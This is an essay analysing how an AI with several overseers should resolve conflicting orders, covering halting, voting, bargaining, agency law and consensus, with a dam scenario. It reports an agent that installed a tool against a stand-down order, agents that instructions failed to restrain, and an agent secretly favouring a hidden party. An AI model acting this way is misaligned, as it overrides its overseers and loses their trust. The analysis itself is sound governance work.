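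Human inaction has also worked well in a crisis. In 1983 a Soviet early warning system signalled an American missile launch, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, chose not to alert his superiors because he believed the alarm was false. He was right, and people sometimes credit him with saving the world, as Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. But his case doesn't straightforwardly support a rule of halting, because an AI that halted and escalated would have passed the false alarm upwards. His silence was also a gamble on one reading of the evidence. If the attack had been real, his superiors would have lost some of the few minutes they had to respond.

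### When nobody agrees who is in command

The chain of command can be unclear even between allies. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, asks what happens when two NATO allies operate one autonomous weapon system but set different thresholds for lethal action. Suppose one ally permits an attack when the AI is at least 90% sure that a target is military, and the other requires 99%. If the AI is 95% sure, only the first ally would permit the attack. An AI that halts whenever the allies disagree therefore applies the stricter threshold to both. Many people would think this is right when civilians are at risk, but an ally whose soldiers are under fire might object, and it may never have agreed to be bound by the other's rules.

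Oktenli recommends that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before anyone deploys a shared system. The allies could then run old cases through both thresholds and find out where they disagree months before a battle.

Better records could settle some other disputes about who is in charge. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a system for Australian government bodies that records the officer accountable for an AI, every delegation of that officer's authority, and every transfer to a successor. Each delegation can only narrow the authority it passes on. If two captains both claimed to command a drone, the AI could look up which of them held a valid delegation. This works as long as everyone accepts the officer at the top of the record.

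Halting can favour one side after a disputed election. Suppose the sitting president and a challenger both claim the presidency, and each names a different defence minister. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends sending ambiguous or high-consequence cases to higher levels of review, but at the top of a state the next level up is one of the claimants, or a court that one of them rejects. If the AI halts, the sitting president keeps the offices, the guards and the codes, which the challenger needs the AI to transfer. That is reasonable if the challenger lost the election and is making false claims, but if the sitting president lost and won't leave, the AI is helping that president stay.

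*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* proposes ensuring that an AI's output can't directly trigger the use of force, so that less would depend on the AI in such a dispute. People would have to carry out each decision, and some might refuse. In Davidson's scenarios, machines have replaced most of those people, so the AI's response matters far more.

### Is a halt still the better choice?

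Someone can accept that halting takes a side and still prefer it to letting an AI choose between rival authorities. A halt is easier to predict, since anyone who knows the present state of the gates or the army knows what the AI will leave in place. It's also usually easier to reverse, because a corps that stayed in its barracks on Tuesday can still move on Wednesday, but it can't undo dispersing a crowd and jamming Congress.

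Some evidence suggests that an AI's own choices are hard to predict. Cuadros and Maiga attribute the unauthorised installation in their university lab to a *directive weighting error*. On their account, nothing enforced a priority between the agent's instructions, so an article about the tool was enough to make "be resourceful" outweigh the order to stand down. If a military AI had the same weakness, Rennick could improve his chances by sending it news reports about foreign infiltration before giving his order. This is one incident, and the explanation is an interpretation of the agent's behaviour. Still, if the AI halted whenever it noticed a conflict, Rennick could influence only whether it noticed one.

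The case for reversibility depends on how much time there is:

| Case | Whom a halt favours | How long people have to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| A general orders a coup | The government, unless the plotters already hold the buildings | Usually days |
| Two people claim the presidency | Whoever is in office | Weeks, though the incumbent can use them to dig in |
| Two allies share a weapon | The ally with the stricter threshold | Until the target attacks or escapes |
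| The dam before the storm | The utility | Until Wednesday afternoon |
| A missile approaches and headquarters is slow | The attacker | Less than four minutes |
| Both aircraft hold their height | Nobody | Seconds |

The argument for halting is strongest when a coup hasn't started yet, and weakest in the aircraft case, where the only good answer was a ranking that both crews already knew. In the cases between, a halt can be reversed for a while and then becomes irreversible, sometimes without any visible sign. The dam would look the same on Wednesday evening as it did that morning, even though the flood agency would have lost the dispute in between.

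Predictability is a somewhat stronger argument for halting, but it covers only what the AI does, not what follows. Anyone who had read Waymo's procedures could have predicted that a car might stop and send a request, but the company doesn't seem to have foreseen what would happen when so many cars did so at once. A predictable halt is also useful to the wrong people. A president who means to stay in office after losing an election can rely on the AI to halt, whereas nobody can rely on an AI's judgement in the same way.

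In a dispute over authority in June 2026, Anthropic objected to a Commerce Department order but withdrew its two models. The halt gave the government what it wanted, and users lost access for up to 19 days. It was reversible because the models still existed and the company could restore them. The effects would have been much harder to undo if a model had leaked a dangerous capability during those 19 days, or if a hospital had depended on the model and had no substitute.

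We can roughly estimate how long an AI should be willing to halt. Suppose it would pick the wrong claimant with probability *p*, a wrong pick would do harm *L*, and each hour of waiting does harm *c*. If waiting leads to the right decision, the AI should be willing to wait up to *pL/c* hours. With a 10% chance of error, a harm of 1,000 units from a wrong pick and 2 units from each hour of waiting, that is 50 hours. If each hour of waiting does 50 units of harm, it is only 2 hours. In a coup, *L* is so large that even an AI that is 99% sure of its choice should probably wait for days, unless the plotters are gaining power in the meantime.

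The formula treats every hour of stopping as equally harmful, which is wrong at the dam, where the harm jumps on Wednesday afternoon. It also needs a value for *p*, and the AI is a poor source for that. An AI that has accepted a forged order or a corrupt memorandum will be confident in its choice, so its estimate of *p* will be lowest when somebody has deceived it. The overseers would do better to set *p* beforehand, using tests in which people try to fool the AI about who is in charge.

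## If the AI arbitrates, what rule should it use?

If the dam's AI can't wait for its overseers to agree, it needs a way to choose between their orders. Six rules are the obvious candidates. They require different information and lead to different results on Monday evening:

| Rule | What the AI has to know | Result at the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Who outranks whom, and on what subjects | Whatever the highest-ranked overseer ordered |
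| Most recent instruction | When each order arrived | Whatever the last caller ordered |
| Most cautious instruction | How dangerous each option is | Depends on whose danger counts |
| Majority vote | How each overseer ranks the options | The lake falls to 85 million cubic metres |
| Bargaining | How much each overseer gains from a deal, compared with no deal | The lake falls to 87.3 million |
| The AI's own judgement | What the overseers would endorse on reflection | Whatever the AI predicts |

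The figures for voting and bargaining are based on the same assumption as before, that each overseer cares only about how close the lake is to the level that overseer prefers. The preferred level is 80 million for the flood agency, 85 million for the regulator and 88 million for the utility. The lake stays at 90 million if nobody acts.

### Obeying the highest rank

Following rank, the Model Spec's main rule, requires the least information, but the AI has to be sure who is speaking. Perez argues that a system must authenticate a stop command and verify that its sender has the authority to require that particular intervention, using means that don't depend on the agent itself. The same applies to an order to open a gate, because an engineer at the utility may be who they claim to be and still have no authority over river flow.

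Current models can mostly apply a ranking, though not dependably. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, which covers 26 models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100 for choosing the right instructions to accept. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, but its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 57.1, perhaps partly because the test gives no credit for badly formatted answers. Conflict also made models worse at carrying out the instructions they should have accepted. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6-Sol and from about 86% to 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

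Even a model that applied the ranking perfectly would ignore how much each overseer has at stake. If the utility ranks first, the model would keep the lake slightly fuller for the utility even when the flood agency wants it lowered to save a town. The licence could rank overseers by subject, with the regulator first on river flow and the flood agency first on storms, but lowering the lake before a storm involves both. The same paper calls its fixed hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". It says that authority in real deployments should come from an explicit, auditable policy, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decision.

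### Obeying whoever spoke last

A single overseer needs the AI to give newer orders more weight than older ones to be able to change their mind. If the AI weighted every order equally, someone who had asked for apples on 364 days would have to ask for oranges 365 times before getting any.

When an AI has several overseers, a rule of following the latest instruction can go against what most of them want. Suppose five overseers vote in turn on whether the AI should do A or B, and their votes are A, A, A, A, B. An AI that treats each vote as a new instruction does B, although four of the five want A. If the same people vote in the opposite order, it does A, even though nobody has changed their mind.

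One fix is to count all the votes in an agreed period together as one decision, which only a later joint decision can replace. Both sequences then lead to A. But someone has to decide when the period closes and who can call another vote. If the losing side can reopen the question whenever it likes, the overseers will again compete to give the last order. This matters most when the action is irreversible, because the last order before the gates open determines the outcome.

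### Obeying the most cautious

Suppose instead that the AI acts only if no overseer considers the action too dangerous. Every overseer then has a veto, because any of them can stop an action by calling it too dangerous. The AI will wrongly block good actions as often as under any other unanimity rule.

The rule gives no answer if each side calls the other's option dangerous. The regulator thinks a low release is cautious because it protects the eggs, while the flood agency thinks a high release is cautious because it lowers the lake and protects the town. The utility may add that a low lake could leave the town without water in August.

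The AI could ask the overseers to score the danger of each option from 0 to 10, then choose the option whose worst score is lowest. Suppose the flood agency gives a full lake a 9 and the utility gives a lowered lake a 6, so the AI lowers the lake. In the next dispute, the utility scores its danger a 10 to get its way. The flood agency soon does the same, and the AI can no longer use the scores to choose between the options.

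The rule works better when all the orders limit the same quantity and everyone agrees which direction is safer. For example, if two doctors set different maximum doses of a drug and a low dose isn't itself dangerous, the AI can reasonably use the lower maximum.

### Majority votes that go in a circle

If the overseers care only about the lake's level, majority voting works well. A level of 85 million beats any lower level because the regulator and the utility prefer it, and it beats any higher level because the regulator and the flood agency prefer it. The winner is always the level the middle overseer likes best. The AI could reach 85 million by Thursday evening by releasing about 19 cubic metres a second, which is within the regulator's limit.

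Things get harder if the overseers care about something else as well. Suppose there are three options (a fast release, a slow release and no release) and the utility has a turbine that only a fast release can drive. It would most like to keep its water, but if it has to lose some, it wants the electricity. The rankings might be:

| Overseer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
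| Flood agency | Fast | Slow | None |
| Regulator | Slow | None | Fast |
| Utility | None | Fast | Slow |

The flood agency and the utility prefer fast to slow, so fast beats slow by two votes to one. The flood agency and the regulator prefer slow to none. The regulator and the utility prefer none to fast. Whichever option the AI chooses, two of its three overseers would prefer the same alternative.

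Suppose three overseers rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. If the AI holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third option always wins, so whoever arranges the votes picks the result. *Fair Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems that serve several parties, cites evidence that different voting rules can give very different outcomes. But if each overseer instead gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, all three options tie with three points.

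Such cycles may be fairly rare. Three overseers can rank three options in 216 combinations, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so the chance of a cycle is about 5.6% if all combinations are equally likely. But real overseers don't rank options at random, and a cycle could occur when the stakes are high.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. His theorem concerns any rule that turns individual rankings into a ranking for the group. If there are at least three options and a finite number of people, at least two, no rule can meet all these conditions:

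- It accepts every possible combination of individual rankings, and always returns a complete group ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting between pairs of options fails the first condition. A strict chain of command satisfies the first three but fails the last, because it makes the top overseer what Arrow called a dictator.

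An AI arbitrating between overseers needs only a rule that picks a single winner, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers such rules. If the rule doesn't use chance, accepts any rankings and allows at least three options to win, then either one overseer is a dictator, who always gets their favourite of those options, or overseers can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Fickinger and colleagues describe Gibbard's later result for rules that use chance. The only ones that never reward misreporting are lotteries over procedures that each either allow only two outcomes or let a single person choose. The AI could therefore obey an overseer drawn at random, but few people would want chance to settle a decision as serious as whether a town floods.

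These theorems rule out a perfect general rule, but they don't show that every rule is bad. Both allow people to have any preferences, and the problem can disappear when preferences follow a simple pattern. For example, suppose the AI aims for the average of the levels the overseers request. Honest requests of 80, 85 and 88 million give 84.3 million. If the utility asks for 99 million instead, the average becomes 88 million, the level it wanted. If the AI aims for the middle request, asking for 99 million changes nothing, and no overseer can gain by lying. Fickinger and colleagues caution that preferences about real tasks often lack such a simple pattern, and the utility's turbine is enough to disrupt that pattern.

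The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also doesn't show how often people can gain by lying, or how much harm the lying does. It applies to halting too. If the AI carries out a release only when all three overseers name it, and otherwise halts, there are more than two possible outcomes. A flood agency that wants a fast release should name the slow one if the other two have done so, because otherwise there will be no release. This misreport is harmless, but it means that the theorem is no reason to prefer halting to arbitration.

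### Splitting the difference by bargaining

Votes record which option an overseer prefers but not how strongly. A rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash in 1950 takes strength of preference into account. For each possible deal, it multiplies together the parties' gains compared with having no deal, then selects the deal with the largest product.

Suppose that without a deal the storm will raise the lake to 96 million cubic metres. That is 16 million from the flood agency's ideal, 11 million from the regulator's and 8 million from the utility's. An overseer's gain is how much closer a deal brings the lake to its ideal:

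| Lake level (millions) | Flood agency's gain | Regulator's gain | Utility's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| 85 | 11 | 11 | 5 | 27 | 605 |
| 85.3 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 | 26.7 | 607 |
| 88 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 512 |

Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the gains, gives 85.3 million. Maximising the sum of the gains would give 85 million, and maximising the smallest gain would give 88 million, so even overseers who agree to bargain have to choose what kind of fairness they want. One advantage of using the product is that it falls to zero if anyone gains nothing. Another is that the result doesn't depend on the units each overseer uses. If the utility multiplies all its figures by ten to exaggerate its need, every product rises tenfold and the same option still has the highest one, whereas maximising the sum would then favour the utility.

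Nash showed that only his bargaining solution meets four conditions: nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, the parties' names don't matter, the units used to measure each party's preferences don't matter, and removing options that nobody would have chosen doesn't change the result. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) explains that the standard proof requires the set of possible results to be closed and convex. Roughly, this means the parties must be able to settle on compromises between any two results. If the options can't be divided or mixed, several deals may tie.

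The weak point of Nash's rule is that it compares settlements with having no deal. If the lake would stay at 90 million without a deal, rather than rise to 96 million, the rule picks 87.3 million. The overseers' preferences haven't changed, but the utility has less to fear from a deadlock, so it gets a better deal. It would also get a better deal if it merely persuaded the AI that it had less to fear. The default's bias therefore still affects the settlement under Nash's rule, though in a milder form.

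It also penalises caution. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), two parties divide a pie and get nothing if they disagree. One is risk neutral and values a share *x* at *x*. The other is risk averse and values its share at √(1 − *x*), so it would rather have half the pie for certain than a coin toss for all of it. The product *x*√(1 − *x*) is largest when *x* is two-thirds, so the risk-averse party gets only a third. An overseer that dreads losing everything would do badly for the same reason, and at the dam, that overseer might well be the one protecting the town.

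The AI may not need exact figures from everyone. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) studies a mediator that doesn't know how much the parties value each outcome and asks only which direction they would like to move from the current proposal. At the dam, all three overseers could answer "higher or lower?" honestly in a minute, though they could also answer strategically.

### Overseers who disagree about the facts

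The utility and the flood agency may disagree about the weather as well as about what they want. Critch and Russell (2017) asked in *Servant of Many Masters* how one AI should serve people whose beliefs differ.

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If they agree beforehand that Alice gets the whole cake if it's red and Bob gets it if it's green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this agreement, although only one of them will get any cake.

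A robot that gave Alice's and Bob's wishes fixed weights couldn't achieve this. With equal weights, it would always split the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30 + 0. Critch and Russell proved that an efficient policy, meaning one that nobody can improve for one person without making it worse for another, has to maximise a sum of this form at every step:

*w*₁ × *P*₁ × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × *E*₂

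Here *w* is a person's starting weight, *P* is the probability, under that person's beliefs, of what the AI has since observed, and *E* is how well the person would expect an action to serve their aims. The AI judges each person's interests using that person's beliefs, and shifts weight towards whoever predicted better. If the two people have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed, as in an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

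The weights can shift quickly. Suppose the utility and the flood agency start with equal weight, and each day the utility gives heavy rain a 20% chance and the flood agency gives it 80%. After one day of heavy rain, the agency has 80% of the weight. After two, it has 94%, and the AI gives what the utility wants a weight of only 6%.

This is efficient in the sense that both overseers would have accepted the bet before it rained. It is less clear that public bodies should make such bets. If the regulator is bad at forecasting rain, the fish would lose their protection even though their value hasn't changed. An overseer that has lost the bet will also want to renegotiate, and Critch and Russell note that the arrangement helps only if people keep to it afterwards.

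*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists further limits. Efficiency is a weak requirement, since an AI that served only the first person would also be efficient. The theorem doesn't guarantee that each person does better than they would without a deal. It assumes that everyone knows what the others believe, and it gives them no reason to be honest about their beliefs or about their alternatives to a deal.

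### Learning what the overseers want

An AI could try to go by what people do instead of what they say. In an *assistance game*, a robot helps a person whose goals it doesn't know at first and must infer from their behaviour. Fickinger and colleagues found that when the robot helps several people, their behaviour can mislead it too. In one simulation, two people each demonstrated a route across a small grid, and the robot pooled the demonstrations to infer what to aim for. An honest demonstration was best for the second person if the two had fairly similar goals, but if their goals differed, the second person did better by acting out a preference they didn't have. This is similar to asking for 99 million cubic metres to raise the average, and Fickinger and colleagues showed that a computer can find the best misleading demonstration quickly.

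They give Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real example. In 2016, pranksters got it to make racist remarks in less than a day, partly by feeding it extreme messages.

The proposed remedy is to have people do some of the work themselves first, so that anyone who gives a misleading demonstration gets a worse result from their own work. In a vote among three people over three options, the share of possible preferences that made lying worthwhile fell from a third to a ninth when people cared as much about their own actions as about the robot's.

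Later work on assistance games has mostly returned to modeling one person. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the approach up to helping one person build in a Minecraft-like world with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a single person's preferences to change over time. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* covers several people with different aims, but it tests only whether models follow a rule they are given, and leaves the general problem of weighing preferences to future work.

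*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains a language model by having two copies of it with conflicting personas negotiate until another model judges that they have settled on a solution. The personas are simulated, so the training can't show whether real overseers would tell the truth.

*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) studies the incentives of people who describe their preferences to AI proxies that act for them. Telling the proxy the truth is the best policy exactly when the proxy, within the range of things it can do, is loyal to the person and not to the platform running it. That condition is hard to meet at the dam, where one AI serves three overseers and can't be wholly loyal to each.

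### Asking what the overseers would endorse

An AI could drop formal rules and do what it thinks the overseers would endorse if they had all the facts and time to reflect. This approach can handle cases nobody foresaw. For example, if the utility orders the AI to keep 880 million cubic metres in a lake that holds far less, a sensible AI will suspect that someone typed an extra zero.

For real disagreements, this rule requires the AI to know more than any of the other rules do. The AI has to predict what each overseer would conclude in a discussion that never takes place, so nobody can check the prediction. Even perfect predictions give a definite answer only if reflection would lead the overseers to agree. If the utility would still want a full lake after hearing everything, the AI has three considered views instead of three orders, and still needs a vote, a ranking or a bargain to choose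 between them.

It also makes the AI harder to correct. An AI that is confident it knows what its overseers would endorse has little reason to wait for their answer, or to change course when one of them objects, since it can assume that the overseer would drop the objection on reflection. Its judgement may also be biased, as the lean towards buyers in Lee and colleagues' tests suggests.

### Does the arbiter become the boss?

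An AI that settles conflicts between its overseers risks becoming the fourth authority at the dam described earlier. Its power grows with the number of disagreements, and it could increase that number by presenting options in ways that divide the overseers. That power may belong to the developer, who can change how the AI decides.

A reasonable reply is that the overseers still make the choice if they set the rule themselves before the dispute. An AI that lowers the lake because the licence gives the flood agency priority before a storm is carrying out their earlier decision, like a referee applying rules that both teams know. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* relies on a similar assumption for its results, that the platform commits to running the rule it has published.

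This reply is weaker the more interpretation the rule needs. Suppose the licence gives the flood agency's orders priority "when a flood is likely". The AI then has to decide which forecast to use, what probability counts as likely, and whether a flooded car park counts as a flood. If one forecast gives a 25% chance and another gives 60%, the AI's choice of forecast decides whose orders prevail.

The overseers could instead write that the flood agency prevails when the national weather service gives at least a 30% chance that the lake will overflow within five days. Then the AI only has to read a number. But precise rules go wrong in cases the overseers didn't imagine. The forecast might be 29% on the day an inspector finds a crack in the dam, or the weather service might be offline. The overseers can add exceptions, but the AI will have to interpret those too.

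If a precise rule settles 95% of a thousand conflicts a year, the AI still decides the other 50 by its own judgement. Those 50 probably include some of the most important conflicts, because rules miss unusual situations. Still, the AI has far less power than if it decided all thousand, and the overseers can examine 50 decisions one by one. *MPAC* requires records that let each party verify afterwards who decided what and on what basis. Such records make it harder for the AI or its developer to stretch the rule unnoticed, although they don't return the decision to the overseers.

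### What the law expects of human agents

People have long acted for several principals at once, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the general American rules on what they owe to each. Two or more people may act as *co-principals* and appoint one agent in the same matter. An agent acting for more than one principal in a transaction between them must deal fairly and in good faith with each. The agent must also tell each principal about the others and disclose any facts that would reasonably affect that principal's judgement, unless the principal already knows them or doesn't want to know them.

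An agent must also obey all of a principal's lawful instructions. None of these provisions ranks co-principals whose lawful instructions clash, so they don't supply the missing rule for the dam. They do restrict how an AI could arbitrate. If it obeyed the flood agency but let the utility believe the utility's order was in force, it would fall short of the standard for a human agent, whichever order was better.

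The law also lets agents interpret their instructions to some extent. Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that an agent has *implied authority* to do what it reasonably understands the task to require. If you ask someone to send a document overnight and don't name a courier, they may choose one. Implied authority covers gaps in one person's instructions, but choosing between two people's contradictory instructions is a much larger step.

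Riedl and Desai also warn against treating software as a human agent. The law can deter people from exceeding their authority by holding them liable, but that threat doesn't work on an AI. An AI agent may also serve a hidden party. In their example, a shopping agent finds an item at $425 but buys it for $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. An AI arbiter might similarly favour whichever overseer was its developer's best customer.

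The closest human counterpart to the dam's AI may be an *escrow agent*, who holds money or documents for two parties until they meet agreed conditions. A ruling on FindLaw treats an escrow holder as only a limited agent of each side, because the two sides' interests conflict. The North Carolina State Bar requires a lawyer in this role to be impartial, follow the escrow agreement, and not argue for either side in a dispute over releasing the money. When a property sale falls through, the contract determines whether the buyer or the seller gets the deposit, according to Illinois ARDC's *Ethics QOM April 2026* (2026), a notice from the state's regulator of lawyers.

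Escrow agents therefore follow a rule that the parties fixed beforehand, and have little freedom to decide what is fair. If both sides claim the money, an agent can start an *interpleader* action, which New York Courts describe as a way to bring rival claimants into one case so that a court can settle everyone's rights. The agent avoids choosing, and the delay usually does little harm. The dam's AI could also be impartial and follow written terms, but interpleader would help only if a court ruled by Wednesday afternoon.

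## How could stopping, escalation and arbitration be combined?

An escrow agent can wait for a court to rule because the money is safe in the meantime. The dam's AI needs a procedure for waiting for its overseers while delay is fairly harmless and then reaching a decision. Computer scientists, company lawyers and diplomats have already developed most of the parts of such a procedure.

### Safety and liveness

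Computer scientists distinguish *safety* properties, which require that something bad never happens, from *liveness* properties, which require that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both terms exactly, treating a program's run as an endless sequence of states. A run that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing that follows can repair it. No finite stretch of a run can break a liveness property, because the good thing could still happen later. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property.

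An AI that halts forever satisfies a safety property (the gates never open over an objection), and one that obeys the first order it receives satisfies a liveness property (every dispute eventually ends in a decision).

Under this definition, "the lake is down to 80 million cubic metres by Thursday evening" is a safety property, although it sounds like liveness, because anyone can see on Thursday evening whether it has failed and nothing can repair the failure afterwards. So an AI that halts before a storm is protecting one safety property at the expense of another, rather than choosing safety over progress.

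### When one party goes silent

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no procedure can guarantee that a group of computers will agree on a yes-or-no answer if one of them may stop without warning. The proof assumes that the computers communicate by sending messages, which always arrive but can take any length of time, and that they have no synchronised clocks.

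The difficulty is that a stopped computer looks exactly like a slow one. The proof has two steps. First, at least one starting position must leave both answers possible. Otherwise, two starting positions that differ only in one computer's initial vote would lead to opposite answers, and if that computer stopped at once, the others couldn't distinguish the two positions. Second, from any undecided position, some order of deliveries leads to another undecided position, even if every message must eventually arrive. An unlucky sequence of deliveries can therefore postpone the decision indefinitely.

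Agreement may still be possible in practice despite the theorem. Fischer and colleagues call for more realistic assumptions about timing, and the dam's overseers can use time limits, which their model excludes. Even with a time limit, if the utility doesn't answer, the AI can't tell whether the phone line is dead or a manager is stalling.

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) supplied one such assumption. Messages may be late or lost for an unknown period, but after that they arrive within a known time. Under the paper's protocols, two working computers never reach opposite decisions, however bad the delays, and they reach a decision once the delays settle down. The group needs at least 2*t* + 1 computers to tolerate *t* that stop, so three can tolerate one. If faulty computers can also send false messages, the group needs 3*t* + 1, so tolerating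 one takes four.

Dwork and colleagues argue against treating any computer that misses a time limit as faulty, because if the limit is too short, every computer could soon count as faulty. Similarly, if an overseer at the dam doesn't respond by the deadline, the dispute should move to its next stage, but the overseer should keep its rights.

### Remedies for a deadlocked board

Companies with two equal owners often plan for deadlock. Their rules may give the chair a *casting vote*, an extra vote that breaks a tie. This is quick, but if the chair is one of the two owners, that owner wins every tie. Under one common *buy-out clause*, one owner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. The owner who names the price doesn't know whether they will be buying or selling, so they have a reason to make it fair. But an owner who can't raise the money has to sell, even at a low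 price. A buy-out clause would be little use for the dam, because the regulator can't sell its legal duties to the utility.

In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, a court may also appoint a *custodian* to run a deadlocked company. Morris James' *Chancery Denies Motion Seeking Appointment of a Receiver* lists three conditions: the directors are deadlocked, the deadlock is causing or threatening irreparable injury to the business, and the shareholders can't end it. The deadlock must generally also have lasted a significant time despite attempts at less drastic remedies, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Custodians* (2022).

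The statute, as LegalFix reproduces it, normally authorises a custodian to continue the company's business, not to wind it up. *Delaware Chancery Court Appoints Custodian for Deadlocked Corporation* (Pileggi, 2009) describes a custodian appointed for a limited time and with limited authority at a company that two brothers owned equally. For companies with few shareholders, the court can appoint a *provisional director* instead, according to FindLaw's *Appointment of custodian for close corporation*.

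The custodian is a good model for a tie-breaker at the dam because a court makes the appointment and neither side can block it. But courts can be slow and cautious. In December 2014 the Delaware court refused to appoint an interim custodian for TransPerfect, a company whose directors and shareholders were each deadlocked (Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog, *Chancery Refuses to Appoint Temporary Custodian for Deadlocked Company*, 2014). The next year it ordered the company's sale, although the business was solvent and profitable (Delaware Business Court Insider, *Chancery Orders Sale of Solvent Company to Resolve Board Deadlock*, 2015). The dam's overseers have three days, so they need a tie-breaker in place before the storm.

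### What silence should mean

Diplomats often use a *silence procedure*, in which the chair circulates a draft that takes effect unless somebody objects by a deadline, so nobody can block a decision just by being unreachable. The UN General Assembly adopted this method in March 2020, when the pandemic prevented normal meetings, and allowed at least 72 hours for objections.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, treats silence as a refusal. In its main example, an agent that wants to place an order worth €50,000 or more must wait up to 600 seconds for a manager's approval. The framework bases the length of the wait on how long people can still undo the action without mounting costs.

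Treating overseers' silence as refusal is a sensible default for purchase orders. But at a dam that has to release water before a storm, it would leave the lake full when the storm arrived, so the AI also needs to know how long the effects of inaction can still be reversed. Silence should probably count as consent when the action is easy to reverse and delay is dangerous, and as refusal when the action is permanent and delay does little harm.

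If somebody objects under a silence procedure, diplomats can refer the matter upwards. In EU foreign policy, for example, a government can cite vital national reasons to stop a majority vote, and the other ministers can refer the question to the heads of government, who decide unanimously. Leaders can make concessions that officials can't, but they may end up in the same deadlock, so a series of referrals needs a last step that doesn't depend on agreement.

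### The combined procedure

The following procedure is a synthesis of these parts. It isn't an existing standard, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

1. The AI authenticates each order and checks that its sender has authority over the subject.
2. If no course of action satisfies every order, the AI freezes only the contested action.
3. It takes the *holding action*, a limited step that the overseers agreed on beforehand to keep the situation safe while they settle the conflict.
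4. It sends every overseer the same message at the same time, covering the conflict, the holding action, the deadline and the default.
5. It starts the clock. The final deadline comes before any option disappears, and sooner if further delay would cost more than a better decision is worth.
6. If the overseers haven't agreed by an earlier cut-off, a named human tie-breaker decides, or a named deputy if the first person is unavailable.
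7. If neither decides in time, the AI carries out a default that the overseers chose in advance.
8. The system logs every step.

The gate controller should enforce the freeze, because instructions alone didn't reliably restrain the agents in ClashBench. *SARC* ranks a control outside the agent's process as the strongest way to enforce a rule. *MPAC* attaches a freeze to the disputed resource, so an agent can't evade it by leaving out the reference to the disputed plan. Under *MPAC*, claiming to be an arbiter without authorisation also has no effect.

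Both frameworks provide for escalation to people. *SARC* forbids a language model from improvising a resolution to a conflict. The people who set up the system must either write a rule for the conflict in advance or send it to a human. Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, recommends human review when stakeholders demand opposite actions. Varshney adds that one identifiable person should be accountable, because people see each member of a group as less responsible as the group grows. This advice comes from a psychological theory of blame, and doesn't show that one person decides better than three.

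The log should record the state of the lake before and after each action, who ordered the action, which rules the system checked, and the results. A separate program can then check the log against the rules without access to the AI model. A clean log shows that the AI followed the procedure, but the procedure itself may still be bad.

Sending every small disagreement through eight steps would exhaust the people involved. Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue among the problems of human oversight. They also sort uses of AI into four tiers, with irreversible harm in the highest. The dam's overseers could reserve the full procedure for large releases and changes to safety limits.

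### Monday to Thursday at the dam

Suppose the dam's licence adopts this procedure, the gates can release at most 100 cubic metres a second, and no water flows in before the storm. The tie-breaker is a river commissioner. The default is to lower the lake to 80 million cubic metres if the national weather service forecasts at least a 30% chance of overflow, and otherwise to hold it at 88 million. This time the forecast chance is 60%.

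At 18:00 on Monday, the AI confirms that the three orders are genuine and incompatible. As a holding action, it begins the undisputed release described earlier, letting out 20 cubic metres a second until the lake reaches 88 million cubic metres at 21:47 on Tuesday.

To get from 88 to 80 million by 18:00 on Thursday, the AI must open the gates fully by 19:47 on Wednesday. Without the holding action, the deadline would have been 14:13, so the early release gains about five and a half hours. Under the licence, the default applies at noon on Wednesday, which leaves a margin of nearly eight hours. The overseers have until 22:00 on Tuesday to agree, after which the commissioner takes over.

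On Tuesday morning the utility objects that it may have to ration water in August if the lake falls below 84 million. The AI doesn't have to judge whether the utility is sincere, because it would take the same steps either way.

If the objection is honest, the utility is willing to bargain. By 15:00 the overseers agree on 84 million, dropping to 80 million if Wednesday evening's forecast is worse. The regulator accepts a flow of 25 cubic metres a second, and the AI needs only about 24 to reach 84 million. If the forecast worsened, it could still reach 80 million by releasing about 71 cubic metres a second.

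A utility that wants to delay might instead request another forecast, then a meeting, then a postponement until its director returns. At 22:00 the case goes to the commissioner, who hears all three overseers and orders the lake lowered to 80 million at 08:00 on Wednesday.

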